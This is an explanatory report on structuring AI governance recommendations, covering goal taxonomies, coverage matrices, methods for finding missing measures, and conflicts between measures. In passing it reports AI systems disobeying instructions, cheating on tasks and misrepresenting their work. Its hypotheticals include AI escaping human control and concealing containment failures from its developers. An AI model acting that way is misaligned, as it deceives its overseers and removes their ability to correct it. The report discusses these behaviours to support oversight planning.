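A 2025 proposal for an AI governance standard applies this approach to a large body of recommendations. The standard is meant to resemble the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. It would show governments what readiness for such AI involves and how far they are from it.

The work began with about 50 overviews of AI safety measures from AI companies, governments, academics and civil society. The author and collaborators listed every measure, split or combined some to bring them to a similar level of detail, and in three rounds grouped them by what each was designed to achieve. Six experts on AI governance then reviewed the result, and their comments led to changes in the definitions and groups. This produced three goals: creating safe transformative AI, ensuring that deployed systems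 are safe, and making society resilient to disruption. Beneath them are nine subgoals:

1. develop the technical means to create safe AI;
2. establish best practices for creating it;
3. make AI development visible to regulators;
4. give governments more control over AI;
5. keep AI systems out of the hands of people who would misuse them;
6. give frontier developers incentives to create safe AI;
7. build resilience to disruption;
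8. build resilience to catastrophe;
9. take cross-cutting measures, which support several goals more than any single one.

This arrangement is useful because it puts rival measures side by side. A government that wants regulatory visibility, for example, can look under the third subgoal, find several ways of getting it and pick the one that suits its laws and budget.

Keeney's question shows that some subgoals are ends and others are means. A society that can withstand a catastrophe is something people want. Government control of AI is a means, and its value depends on what the government does with it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. That government would have made progress on the fourth subgoal while making the world more dangerous. Incentives for developers are also a means to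 the first two subgoals, so a tax credit for companies that follow a safety standard could go under the second or the sixth. The Sustainable Development Goals have the same weakness, since the seventeenth is to strengthen the means of implementing the others.

The cross-cutting class causes a different problem. A measure that serves several goals needs a link to each of them. If it appears only in the cross-cutting class, a reader looking for ways to inform regulators won't find it, even if it would improve visibility more than anything under the third subgoal.

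Arrows in the taxonomy mark dependencies, which the author defines as one element generally having significant implications for the success of another. For example, developing the technical means to create safe AI comes before establishing safety practices. An arrow could mean that the first element is indispensable to the second, helps it a little or hinders it. A planner therefore can't derive a timetable from the arrows, and the author lists a more detailed map of these relations as a next step.

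The author also acknowledges that the taxonomy is unfinished. It has two marked gaps, and the part on resilience is more abstract than the rest. Review by six experts could show whether the groups made sense to knowledgeable readers, but not whether the taxonomy would help governments choose better measures.

### Sorting by type, risk, stage or actor

Recommendations can also be sorted by type of measure, which is mainly how Saeri and colleagues at MIT grouped their 831 mitigations. Their four categories are governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. These divide into 23 subcategories, such as "whistleblower reporting and protection" and "staged deployment". The team first tried several other structures and found that a mixture of two, the stage of an AI system's life and the distinction between technical and human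 targets, fit the largest share of items.

The choice of ordering has a large effect on where the three proposals end up.

| Sorted by | Disclosure of computing power | Alignment research | Agreement to slow development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of measure (MIT) | System documentation or risk disclosure | Model alignment, or no category if the measure is funding | No obvious category |
| Risk | Loss of control and others | Loss of control | Loss of control, conflict between states |
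| Stage of the system's life | Development and internal use | Mainly development | No single stage |
| Actor | Companies and a regulator | Researchers, companies and funders | National governments |
| Goal | Governments know how far automation has gone | AI systems pursue intended aims | AI improves no faster than people can check it |

Sorting by type suits people who carry out similar tasks. A compliance officer can find everything about documentation in one place, and an auditor can start a checklist from the testing category. But the categories mostly describe what goes on inside a company. Saeri and colleagues list disclosure of computing resources as an example of system documentation and the reporting of large training runs as an example of risk disclosure, which puts two closely related duties in different subcategories. They couldn't classify "supporting external safety research"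 or the creation of national AI governance institutes. A research programme therefore fits the taxonomy only as a technique that a developer applies, and a treaty hardly fits anywhere.

Sorting by risk groups measures that address the same danger, even if they have nothing else in common. This is useful for someone who worries mainly about one risk, such as engineered viruses. Saeri and colleagues call a map from mitigations to risks a critical next step for their database. But this ordering is too coarse for the three proposals. All three would go under loss of control, which doesn't show how they work or whether a government needs them all. Sorting by risk also leaves out the benefits of AI that would be lost in a slowdown.

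A plan ordered by stage lists what a developer should do before training, before release and afterwards. This works less well when a company uses a model to build the next one. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant systems internally, and that current reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what companies should report. If the planner takes "deployment" to mean public release, a model that spends months doing research inside the company would still count as in development, and the safeguards listed under deployment would come too late.

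Sorting by actor gives each organisation its list of tasks. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* adds two useful columns to this ordering, one for the levers each actor has over AI and one for how others could influence the actor's use of them. A charity can't sign a treaty, for example, but it may be able to influence the officials who negotiate one. Sorting by actor works less well for measures that need several actors at once. Disclosure requires a company to report and a regulator with staff who can read the reports. If these two tasks belong on different lists, nobody may notice that one is missing.

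Saeri and colleagues placed 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%) in their taxonomy. This is the strongest-looking result for any of these orderings, but it measures how well the categories fit the items, and the team had designed them to fit. They sorted the items, changed the taxonomy to accommodate those left over, tried it on a new document and went through this process three times. The 98% figure comes from the same 13 documents. A good fit also doesn't show that the categories help anyone choose between mitigations, since an alphabetical list would have placed all 831.

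A taxonomy can also classify a high share of mitigations by having very broad classes. "Testing and auditing" and "risk management" together hold 252 mitigations, or 30% of the total. An official with money for five measures would learn little from knowing that 127 candidates belong to the same class. Saeri and colleagues say their taxonomy doesn't evaluate effectiveness, cost or interactions, which are most of what the official needs to know.

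A direct test would give one group of officials the taxonomy and another the plain list, ask both to choose measures within a budget, and compare how many important goals each group neglected and how often it paid for the same thing twice. Neither the MIT team nor the governance standard reports such a test.

If each record has separate fields for actor, stage, risk and goal, a planner can sort the records in a spreadsheet by any of them. The planner should choose measures by the goals they serve, because only the goal field shows what a measure is for. Sorting the chosen measures by actor then gives a list of tasks for each actor.

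### Placing the three proposals

A plan needs to specify how each recommendation serves its goal, because recommendations can do so in at least three ways. An action contributes directly if its success brings the subgoal closer without anyone doing more. It enables another action if the subgoal gets closer only once someone uses the result. It buys time if it postpones the subgoal's deadline.

Suppose, for example, that AI systems will be able to escape human control in 2029, but researchers won't know how to prevent this until 2031. Better research might produce a solution by 2028, or a slowdown might delay the dangerous systems until 2032. Either would be enough in this example. A reporting rule changes neither date directly, but it may lead a government to fund the research or agree to the slowdown.

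**Disclosure of computing power** contributes directly to one subgoal, that governments know how far automation has gone. Otherwise, it supports other measures. The figures would show whether a slowdown is necessary and make some limits workable, since a state can't limit the computing power that companies use for AI-run research if nobody measures it. They would be less useful for checking a treaty, because a rival state has little reason to believe figures that an American company reports to the American government. Verification therefore needs its own record, and Chan and colleagues list it separately.

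**Alignment research** looks like the most direct contribution of the three, because it addresses whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Its contribution is still partly enabling, because a method has no effect unless companies adopt it. "Fund alignment research" and "use the resulting methods in training" should therefore be separate records with different owners. The research also supports the slowdown. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, and research is needed to determine which measures are adequate.

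Alignment research may also have an unwelcome effect. Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. Research that fixed these faults would make AI systems safer, but it would also remove something that now slows automated research. Alignment research can still be a good idea, but its record needs a link to the subgoal about pace, with a note that the research could work against that subgoal.

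**An international agreement to slow development** directly serves the subgoal that AI improves no faster than people can check it. It helps with the subgoals on alignment and theft only by giving people more time to work on them. In an open letter that Zvi reproduces, employees of AI companies write that society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They ask only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so their request belongs in a separate record, listed as enabling the agreement.

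The value of a slowdown depends on what people do with the time. One signatory from Google DeepMind writes that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Until they can, the signatory writes, the option of a slowdown is necessary. On this view, the research determines when the slowdown can end. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more sceptical and asks how better oversight would solve the problem if AI systems improve themselves beyond human ability. If he is right, the time has to be spent on something other than the security measures and oversight that the letter mentions.

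The value of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. Zvi quotes a commentator who used to think that slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commentator changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents now speed up the best alignment researchers, and thinks that six extra months could be decisive. This speedup is also a reason to design the agreement carefully, because a slowdown that kept better agents from alignment researchers would delay their work too. In the invented case above, if the agreement delayed the danger from 2029 to 2032 but also delayed the solution from 2031 to 2033, the plan would still fail.

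Delaying a model's release is another measure. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Such restrictions may delay misuse by customers, but they don't by themselves stop a company from using a model in its own research, so the plan shouldn't link them to the subgoal about the pace of automated research.

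Chan and colleagues fear that a state with a modest lead could use an intelligence explosion to gain a decisive military advantage, and that its rivals could threaten or take pre-emptive action to prevent this. An agreement that the main powers trusted would also reduce this danger directly, even if it gave researchers no useful extra time. However, it would delay some of AI's benefits.

The full set of links looks like this.

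| Subgoal | Disclosure of computing power | Alignment research | Agreement to slow development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments know how far automation has gone | Direct | None | Direct, if it includes inspections |
| AI systems pursue intended aims, or people notice and stop them | Enables: shows how much AI work needs supervision | Direct, once companies use the results | Buys time |
| AI improves no faster than people can check it | Enables: shows whether limits are necessary and gives regulators something to limit | Enables: helps to set the conditions for going faster; may also speed up automation | Direct |
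| Nobody steals the most capable models | None | None | Buys time |
| States don't fight over a lead in AI | Enables: supplies early-warning figures that states could share | None | Direct |
| People benefit from AI soon | None | Direct, if it makes AI more reliable | Works against |

No single cell would fully describe the agreement. A planner who filed it only under the pace of AI would miss both its cost and the case for it as a way to prevent war. The paper by Chan and colleagues similarly lists international agreements twice, once among the ways to pace automated research and once among the ways to reduce the risk of conflict.

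A recommendation linked to several goals isn't therefore several times as valuable. Keeney warns that scoring means objectives as well as the fundamental objectives they serve counts the same benefit twice. Suppose disclosure is valuable because it helps governments decide when to slow down. A planner who scores it separately for visibility, the slowdown and human control has counted one effect three times. The planner should give points only for the ends, and use the links to show how the action leads to them. Each record also needs just one owner and one budget entry, however many rows it appears in.

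## How can one tell that a recommendation is missing?

A gap in a plan can have three causes, and each needs a different response. If nobody has ever proposed the action, someone has to think of it. If somebody has proposed it but the planner lost it when turning the source documents into a plan, rereading them will recover it. If many people have proposed it but nobody is working on it, another report in its favour will achieve little, because it needs a person with time and money.

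Lost recommendations are the easiest to find, as long as the planner has kept records linking the sources to the plan. Every record should end with a status: kept, merged into another record, or rejected for a stated reason. To check the records, a second person picks passages at random from the source documents and traces each one forward to the plan. If 3 out of 50 recommendations can't be traced to a status, roughly 6% of the others are probably lost too.

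Records that fit no category are especially easy to lose. Saeri and colleagues had 16 mitigations left over after sorting their 831, and they published a list of those 16. They came from 8 of the 13 documents, and most concerned quality assurance or a company's strategy and communications. A planner who started from the taxonomy's 23 subcategories would miss them.

### Reading the empty cells

A coverage matrix is a table of recommendations against goals or risks, in which empty cells show possible gaps. The matrix below matches 24 of the roughly 50 proposals in the five example documents to the nine subgoals of the proposed AI governance standard. To keep the table short, each proposal appears only under the subgoal it serves most directly.

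| Subgoal | Todd | Strategic Foresight Group | Institute for Progress | Scientists' letter | California panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical means to create safe AI | Faster alignment research | | | | |
| 2. Best practices | | Testing before release | | High-assurance containment; standards from an international body | Independent testing; verified shutdown protocols |
| 3. Visibility to regulators | Standards body that publishes test results; duty to report capabilities; whistleblower protection | 72-hour incident reports | Incident reports that identify internal use | Registry of containment failures | 48-hour incident reports; whistleblower protection |
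| 4. Government control | Emergency off-switch | Common minimum safeguards | AI Verification Consortium | | Emergency shutdown power; limits on AI that designs AI |
| 5. Keeping AI from people who would misuse it | | | Tracking of chip sales | | |
| 6. Incentives for developers | | | | | Proof of compliance as a condition of further development |
| 7. Resilience to disruption | | | | | |
| 8. Resilience to catastrophe | Air filtration | | | | |
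| 9. Cross-cutting measures | Training for civil servants | | At least $84 million a year for the federal AI center | | |

Of the 45 cells, 27 are empty, but most of these don't matter. California's panel doesn't need to recommend air filtration if Todd already does. The rows for each subgoal are more informative. All five documents address visibility, while four subgoals depend on a single document each. Without Todd's essay, the table would contain nothing on alignment research or surviving a catastrophe.

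No entry in the table serves resilience to disruption. The planner should first reread the thirty or so proposals that are not in the table, because one of them may belong in that row. If none does, the planner should search other documents. Proposals to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI are common, so an empty row would reflect the choice of sources, not a lack of ideas in the field.

Some entries also depend on a coder's guess about a recommendation's purpose. Tracking chip sales could help keep AI from people who would misuse it, or help a government control AI development. If the coder chose the second purpose, the fifth row would be empty as well.

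A matrix can only show gaps in the rows it has, so the planner needs a second list that somebody else made for a different reason, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 subdomains. None of the 24 proposals in the table directly addresses discrimination, environmental harm, the welfare of AI systems, or the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The planner has to decide whether each of these is a gap or outside the plan's scope, and record the decision. Discrimination may well be outside the scope of a plan about catastrophes. The risks from interacting systems are harder to exclude, since a group of systems could cause damage that no test of a single system would predict.

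*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 24 subdomains for a much larger matrix, which covers 684 US federal documents proposed or enacted from January 2020 to January 2026. None mentions AI welfare. Nine mention the risks of interacting systems, and only one of those treats them in detail.

Hung and colleagues measure breadth and depth separately. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that come with explicit measures and clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. More documents mention the security of AI systems than any other risk, but only 73 of those 332 (22%) cover it in depth. Toxic content appears in only 38 documents, of which 17 (45%) cover it in depth. No risk reached a depth of 50%. In a matrix of ticks, security would have almost nine times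 as many as toxic content, though most of its ticks would stand for a few sentences at most. It's therefore better to write in each cell what the recommendation would make someone do.

Thin coverage doesn't prove there is a gap. Only 20% of the documents on fraud and manipulation mention finance, a sector that experts rated extremely vulnerable to them. But the collection contains documents about AI and mostly leaves out general laws, which already regulate banks heavily. Hung and colleagues offer their results as a guide to where to investigate further.

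Full cells can be wrong too. Hung and colleagues' documents were classified by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification project, warns that such models tend to record coverage where there is little or none. In the pilot version of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model had misapplied the category "governance failure", so the team couldn't use the finding that this was one of the most covered risks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the pilot by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still lists governance failure among the three most covered risks. A false entry can do more damage than an empty cell, because nobody looks for a gap where the row appears full, so the planner should also read the passages behind a sample of the full cells.

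The MIT scan of mitigations also has categories with few entries, including only 9 of the 831 mitigations under model alignment, 8 under staged deployment and 8 under protections against conflicts of interest. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears doesn't show how important it is, so someone still has to find out whether authors neglect these measures or just rarely mention them.

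The number of documents that include a recommendation gives a first hint. Whistleblower protection accounts for only 10 mitigations, but 7 of the 13 documents include it, so it may just take few words to recommend. Protections against conflicts of interest, such as limits on the stake that one investor may hold, appear in only 3 documents, which looks more like neglect. Model alignment accounts for only 9 mitigations, in 5 documents, but the team was looking for frameworks of risk mitigations, and most alignment research is in technical papers. The low count therefore doesn't mean that hardly anyone works on alignment.

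### Comparing the plan with real incidents

Lists of risks and recommendations mostly contain what their authors thought of in advance. Past incidents provide a different check, because people had to respond to them whether or not anyone had recommended a response.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used incidents to look for gaps in the MIT taxonomy. They collected 9,705 news articles from three public databases of AI incidents, one of them run by the OECD. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, extracted what people had done in response, and 6,893 of the articles described at least one such action. The model then drafted categories from batches of 2,000 incidents at a time. The researchers compared the drafts by hand with MIT's 23 subcategories and grouped whatever didn't match. This gave them four new categories:

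- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a system or disabling a feature;
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines;
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or a ban on public purchasing;
- avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility.

These contain seven new subcategories. The researchers added two more to existing categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support.

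When the model labelled the responses with the extended taxonomy, 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%, were for the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion because they divide the new labels by the 14,365 old ones. That percentage measures how often the new labels came up in news stories relative to the old ones, and doesn't mean that the taxonomy covers 67% more ways to reduce risk.

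Even so, 40% is a lot for a taxonomy to miss. A likely reason is that the 13 source documents mostly advise developers on how to prevent harm, whereas news stories cover what courts, regulators, customers and companies do afterwards. The example documents may have the same weakness. Four of the five recommend incident reports, but none of the 24 proposals in the table covers investigating the causes of an incident or compensating the people it harmed. Both would be good topics for a further search.

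The study has several limits. Reporters hear about lawsuits and apologies more often than about changes to a company's training methods, so the news probably exaggerates how common public responses are. The researchers checked 300 labelled texts by hand and improved their instructions to the model until they were satisfied, but they report no accuracy rate. Changing the instructions shifted each category's share of the labels by only 1% to 3%, so the model was consistent, but its labels could still be wrong.

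Despite its title, the paper also doesn't show what works. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after a dispute over a refund, but the study doesn't test whether suspending chatbots prevents more harm than correcting them would. Denial probably reduces no harm, and Popchanovska and colleagues themselves describe it as a way to limit liability. It doesn't belong in a plan as a recommendation, although a planner should expect companies to try it. Incident databases also omit types of disaster that haven't happened yet.

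### Supposing that every action succeeds

To find an action that nobody has proposed, the planner can ask whether the goal would be met if everyone carried out the whole plan perfectly. This is the same test used for an AND branch.

Suppose the goal is for humans to keep control of AI, and the plan consists of alignment research. The research succeeds, and the researchers publish a reliable way to make AI systems pursue their developers' aims. A developer that adopts this method might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining its models and delay its next product, while a competitor that kept its old method would spend nothing. If no law or contract requires developers to adopt the new method, some may not, and people could still lose control of AI even though every action in the plan succeeded.

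The California panel's rules on testing and proof of compliance would fill part of this gap. But the state's standards would have to require the new method or something equally good, and the testers would need a way to tell whether a model meets them. A developer outside California's jurisdiction could ignore these rules, though the Strategic Foresight Group's minimum safeguards might bind it if its government joined the compact. So this exercise gives us at least three things to look for: a standard based on the research, a test for compliance, and a way to deal with developers in countries that don't take part.

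BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, lists four essential criteria for plans. The first is sufficiency, which means that carrying out all the actions should leave the world in a good state, with at least misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control dealt with. The plan should also consist of actions people can take rather than events the planner hopes for, be feasible, and cover all the actions needed, not just those for one country or the next few years. Ideally, it should also be clear, robust, informed by evidence, specific and positive about the future.

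The 24 proposals in the table fail the sufficiency test. They don't address authoritarianism, because nothing in them limits what a government may do with an emergency shutdown power or a cap on AI research. Checking the proposals against the nine subgoals wouldn't have revealed this gap, because none of the subgoals concerns abuse of power by governments.

A planner could pass the test too easily by adding an impossible action, such as "all states stop developing advanced AI tomorrow". BlueDot's feasibility criterion is meant to prevent this by generally ruling out plans in which actors must take significant actions against their own interests. Taken literally, this would exclude much regulation, since few companies want to pay for an audit. It makes more sense to ask whether something else in the plan changes those interests. A company may accept an expensive rule if it also binds competitors,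 or if the fine for breaking it is higher than the cost of obeying.

A plan that fails the sufficiency test needs more actions, because it wouldn't reach its goal even with perfect luck. Passing the test is much less informative, since some actions will surely fail. BlueDot therefore also wants plans to be robust, meaning that they still work when parts of them break.

### Looking for what could defeat each subgoal

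In obstacle analysis, a technique from requirements engineering, the planner lists everything that could defeat each subgoal, then looks for a recommendation that addresses each obstacle. The table shows this analysis for the subgoal "governments learn of every serious containment failure within days".

| Obstacle | Proposals that answer it |
|---|---|
| The developer doesn't notice the failure | None |
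| The developer notices and keeps quiet | Whistleblower protection (Todd, California panel) |
| The AI system conceals what it did | None |
| The developer is in a country without a reporting rule | International registry (scientists' letter), if the developer's country takes part |
| Officials receive the report but can't judge how serious it is | Training for civil servants (Todd); more money for the federal center (Institute for Progress) |

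Visibility was the fullest row in the coverage matrix, with eight proposals from all five documents. Yet none of them addresses two of these obstacles, because a duty to report applies only to failures that the developer knows about. A planner could fill the gap with two new records. One would require developers to log their most capable models' actions on a separate system that the models can't alter. The other would require developers to stage occasional containment failures to test whether their staff notice. Someone has quite possibly proposed both already, so the planner should search for them before writing them.

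The answers have obstacles of their own. For example, whistleblower protection won't help if employees don't know whom to call. The planner can stop when the remaining obstacles are unlikely or tolerable, and should list them as accepted risks. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the planner accepted an obstacle or never thought of it.

The main weakness of this method is that the list includes only the obstacles its maker can think of. People who wrote a plan are badly placed to see how it could fail, so it would be better to ask someone who might want to get round it. A company lawyer given an hour to find ways to avoid filing an incident report will probably find more than the official who drafted the rule.

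### Estimating how many recommendations a search missed

A planner can use capture-recapture to estimate how many recommendations are missing. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases their registers have missed, and ecologists use it to count wild animals.

Suppose two people search independently for recommendations on the same subject. The first finds 60 and the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second person therefore found half of the first person's 60. If their 50 are also about half of all the recommendations, the total is about 100. Together the two have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, which leaves about 20 that neither found.

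*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applied the method to death records from official and church sources. Its formula gives the number of missing items directly:

x = bc / a

In this formula, a is the number of items in both sources, and b and c are the numbers that appear in only one of them. In the example, x = 30 × 20 / 30 = 20. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used Chapman's version, in which the total is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of items on both. For the example, this version gives a total of about 99, so about 19 items are missing.

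Both formulas assume that an item on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is often untrue of official registers. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway. When the police and the labour inspectors know about a death at work, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard that it happened at work, and records this on the death certificate. The same deaths then appear in several registers, which makes the registers look more complete than they are.

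Experts who read each other's reports cause the same problem. Suppose there are 100 recommendations, and the second searcher has read the first one's list. The second searcher again finds 50, but 40 of them are now on the first list. The estimated total falls to 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The two have found 70 items between them, so the estimate is that 5 are missing, when the true number is 30. Famous proposals have a similar effect even if the searchers have never heard of each other. Any search will find incident reporting, while both searchers may miss an unusual idea in an appendix.

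The estimate can also be too high. If one person searches American think tanks and the other searches Chinese ministries, few items will overlap even if both search thoroughly. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the coders fail to recognise 5 of the 30 shared items because the wording differs, the counted overlap falls to 25 and the estimated total rises to 120.

With only two sources, one can't tell how dependent they are on each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. The Bohol researchers found two of the official sources so closely linked that they combined the two before comparing them with the church records. A planner can likewise combine all the documents from one circle of authors and compare them with documents from people outside it. Even then, the result depends on the statistical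 model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models that estimated how many articles a medical literature review had missed, and one gave 82 while the other gave 127. If the experts know each other's work, it's safest to treat an estimate of 20 missing recommendations as "probably more than 20".

The estimate covers only recommendations that somebody has written down. Two searchers could produce identical lists, giving an estimate of zero missing, even if the whole field had overlooked a necessary action. The sufficiency test and obstacle analysis are better suited to finding such actions.

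### Proposals that nobody is working on

Some policy advocates call good ideas "orphaned policies" when nobody is turning them into usable text or promoting them to the people who could adopt them. These are hard to spot in a coverage matrix, because a popular proposal fills its cell even if nobody is working on it.

In 2020, for example, the research organisation GovAI proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. Five years later, American advocates still knew of no sample clause that a company could add to its charter. Those who lobbied for compulsory insurance for frontier developers also never settled how much cover the law should require.

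To find orphans, the planner has to look beyond the documents and ask whether anyone has drafted the text of each recommendation, whether anyone is presenting it to a person who can adopt it, who is paying for the work, and what has happened in the last six months. The planner can find some of the answers in bill trackers and funders' lists of grants, and get much of the rest from a few phone calls. Incident reporting is clearly not an orphan, since it has the backing of a federal bill and a Californian panel. Todd's standards body, which still has no owner, might be one.

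The record should include the answers and the stage the proposal has reached. A proposal with a sponsor may still arrive too late. Hung and colleagues found that several of the enacted federal documents took over a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days.

Not every missing recommendation belongs in the plan, because some ideas look good in a sentence and worse on closer inspection. Compulsory insurance could make companies less careful, because the insurer would pay for part of the damage. Easier visas for foreign AI researchers, which some advocates favour as a way to widen the American lead, could also make espionage easier. Writing a three-page draft bill is an easy way to expose such problems, because the writer has to decide who will do what. Advocates who drafted an American AI safety bill had to choose a government department to run it, and learned that NIST, which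 isn't a regulator, had no interest in enforcing anything.

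## How can one tell that recommendations conflict or depend on each other?

A recommendation added to fill a gap may conflict with one already in the plan. Suppose a plan already recommends protecting models from theft, and a planner adds a rule that developers must log everything their most capable models do. The logs would help investigators after an incident, but they would also help a thief learn how a model works. Both recommendations may be worth keeping, but someone has to notice the conflict, or the developer will discover it only when trying to follow both.

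### Five kinds of conflict

Two recommendations conflict if carrying out one makes the other impossible, more expensive or less useful. The table lists five ways this happens, with a question to help detect each.

| Kind of conflict | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | Can the actor obey both in the same case? | Tighten export controls on AI chips; loosen them |
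| Different values for the same rule | Does any single value satisfy both? | Keep incident records for at least five years; delete them after one |
| Competition for money or staff | Do the two together need more than there is? | Audit every major developer in depth; expand the federal testing center |
| Harmful side effect | What else does the action change, and does that defeat the other's purpose? | Put a surcharge on auditors' fees; make audits thorough |
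| Opposed goals | If both succeeded completely, would both authors be satisfied? | Bring all advanced AI into one national project; keep any single project from dominating |

Recommendations that set different values are often compatible. Meeting the stricter of two maximums satisfies both, so a company that reports incidents within 48 hours also meets a 72-hour deadline. Likewise, meeting the higher of two minimums satisfies both. Two recommendations conflict when one sets a minimum that is higher than the other's maximum. The five-year minimum in the table comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises. If a privacy rule made companies delete the same records after a year, they would have no lawful option.

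Competition for staff is easy to miss if the planner compares recommendations only in pairs. Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every major developer in depth, and Todd calls the shortage of technically knowledgeable people in government an especially pressing bottleneck. California's licensed auditors, the agencies that license them, the federal center and a new standards body would all recruit from much the same group. Suppose that group has 300 people and each of the four employers needs 100. Any two or three of them could fill their posts, but all four couldn't. The planner therefore has to add up the demand for each scarce resource across the whole plan.

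Recommendations in the same document can conflict through their side effects. The California panel wants thorough independent audits. According to CalMatters, it also wants to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing initiative, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge would make each hour of auditing more expensive, which gives companies a reason to push for fewer hours. The effect may be small, but a planner who compares only recommendations from different documents would miss it.

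Goals that look opposed sometimes serve a common goal. Todd mentions people who want a single "Manhattan project" for AI because it would prevent a race between companies. He rejects a single leading project because it could gain undue power and nobody would have a backup if it went wrong. Both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about whether competition or concentration is more likely to cause one. This is partly a question of fact, and a planner can record it that way. If two authors still disagree at the top of the goal tree, for example about whether any country should dominate the future, more evidence probably won't help.

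### Dependency and redundancy

One recommendation depends on another if it works only, or much better, once the other is in place. To test for this, the planner can ask what the first would still achieve if the second were never carried out.

California's proposed cap on automated AI research, for example, depends on regular reports of how companies divide their computing power, because officials couldn't enforce it without them. The reports in turn depend on a legal definition of AI research that, as Wiblin puts it, companies "can't relabel their way around". But the reports don't depend on the cap, since researchers could learn from them even if the state never imposed one. Dependencies like these limit the order in which a planner can schedule actions.

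Two recommendations are redundant if they achieve the same result, so that once one works, the other adds little. Unlike duplicates, redundant recommendations can call for quite different actions. For example, requiring companies to report incidents and allowing employees to report them to the authorities could both inform the government of the same accident.

Redundancy can be useful. Like the alternatives in an OR branch, two reporting laws, one Californian and one federal, are safer than one as long as they don't fail together. Some problems would affect only one law. Wiblin expects companies to argue in court that California is reaching beyond its borders, an argument that wouldn't work against a federal law, while a president can veto a federal bill but not a Californian one. Others would affect both. If a developer never notices an incident, it won't report it to either government,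 so the second law adds no protection.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good one, as many developers hope, only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. A planner should therefore record each measure's likely cause of failure before deciding that a redundant measure is a useful backup.

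### Too many pairs to read

A set of n recommendations contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The fifty or so proposals in the example documents give about 1,225 pairs, which one person spending two minutes on each could read in a week. The 831 mitigations in the MIT database give 344,865 pairs, which would take six to seven years at the same rate. The 4,784 recommendations that IFP extracted give 11,440,936 pairs, which would take more than two centuries.

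Most of these pairs have nothing to do with each other. Nobody needs to spend two minutes on whether air filtration in offices conflicts with protection for whistleblowers. A planner can use the fields in each record to screen the pairs first, and have people judge only those that share at least one of four things:

- the actor, because one body may receive contradictory instructions or more work than it can do;
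- the object, such as the weights of a frontier model, because two actors may want to do incompatible things to it;
- a scarce resource, which needs an extra field in the record;
- the goal, because measures with the same goal are often redundant or depend on each other.

Screening works well only if the groups are small. Fifty records spread evenly over ten actors leave 10 pairs to check per actor, or 100 in total. But the 127 mitigations that the MIT team classed as testing and auditing give 8,001 pairs, and IFP's 194 recommendations on export controls give 18,721. The planner should divide such groups by a more specific object, for example by separating tests for biological risks from tests for cyberattacks.

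The screening is most likely to miss harmful side effects, because the recommendation an action undermines may have a different actor, object and goal. Adding a field for what else each action would change, and comparing it with the purposes of the other records, helps to find these conflicts. The planner should also judge a random sample of the pairs that the screening removed, to estimate how many conflicts it missed. A language model could do a first sort of the pairs that pass the screening, as long as people check a sample of its results.

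### Scoring how one action affects another

The remaining pairs differ a lot in how much they matter. An interaction matrix is a table that scores how much each recommendation helps or hinders each of the others. The most widely used scale comes from *Map the Interactions Between Sustainable Development Goals* (Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck, 2016). It has seven points, shown here with examples from AI safety.

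| Score | Name | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Achieving one is inseparable from achieving the other | The state can have a model shut down; the developer has a working way to shut it down |
| +2 | Reinforcing | One directly helps the other | Verification technology helps an agreement to slow AI development |
| +1 | Enabling | One creates conditions that favour the other | Trained civil servants make incident reports more useful |
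| 0 | Consistent | Neither has a significant effect on the other | Air filtration and whistleblower protection |
| −1 | Constraining | One limits the options for the other | A cap on AI-run research rules out some ways to speed up alignment research |
| −2 | Counteracting | One works against the other | A national drive to speed up AI research leaves people less time to check the results |
| −3 | Cancelling | One makes the other impossible | Publishing a model's weights makes it impossible to keep them from thieves |

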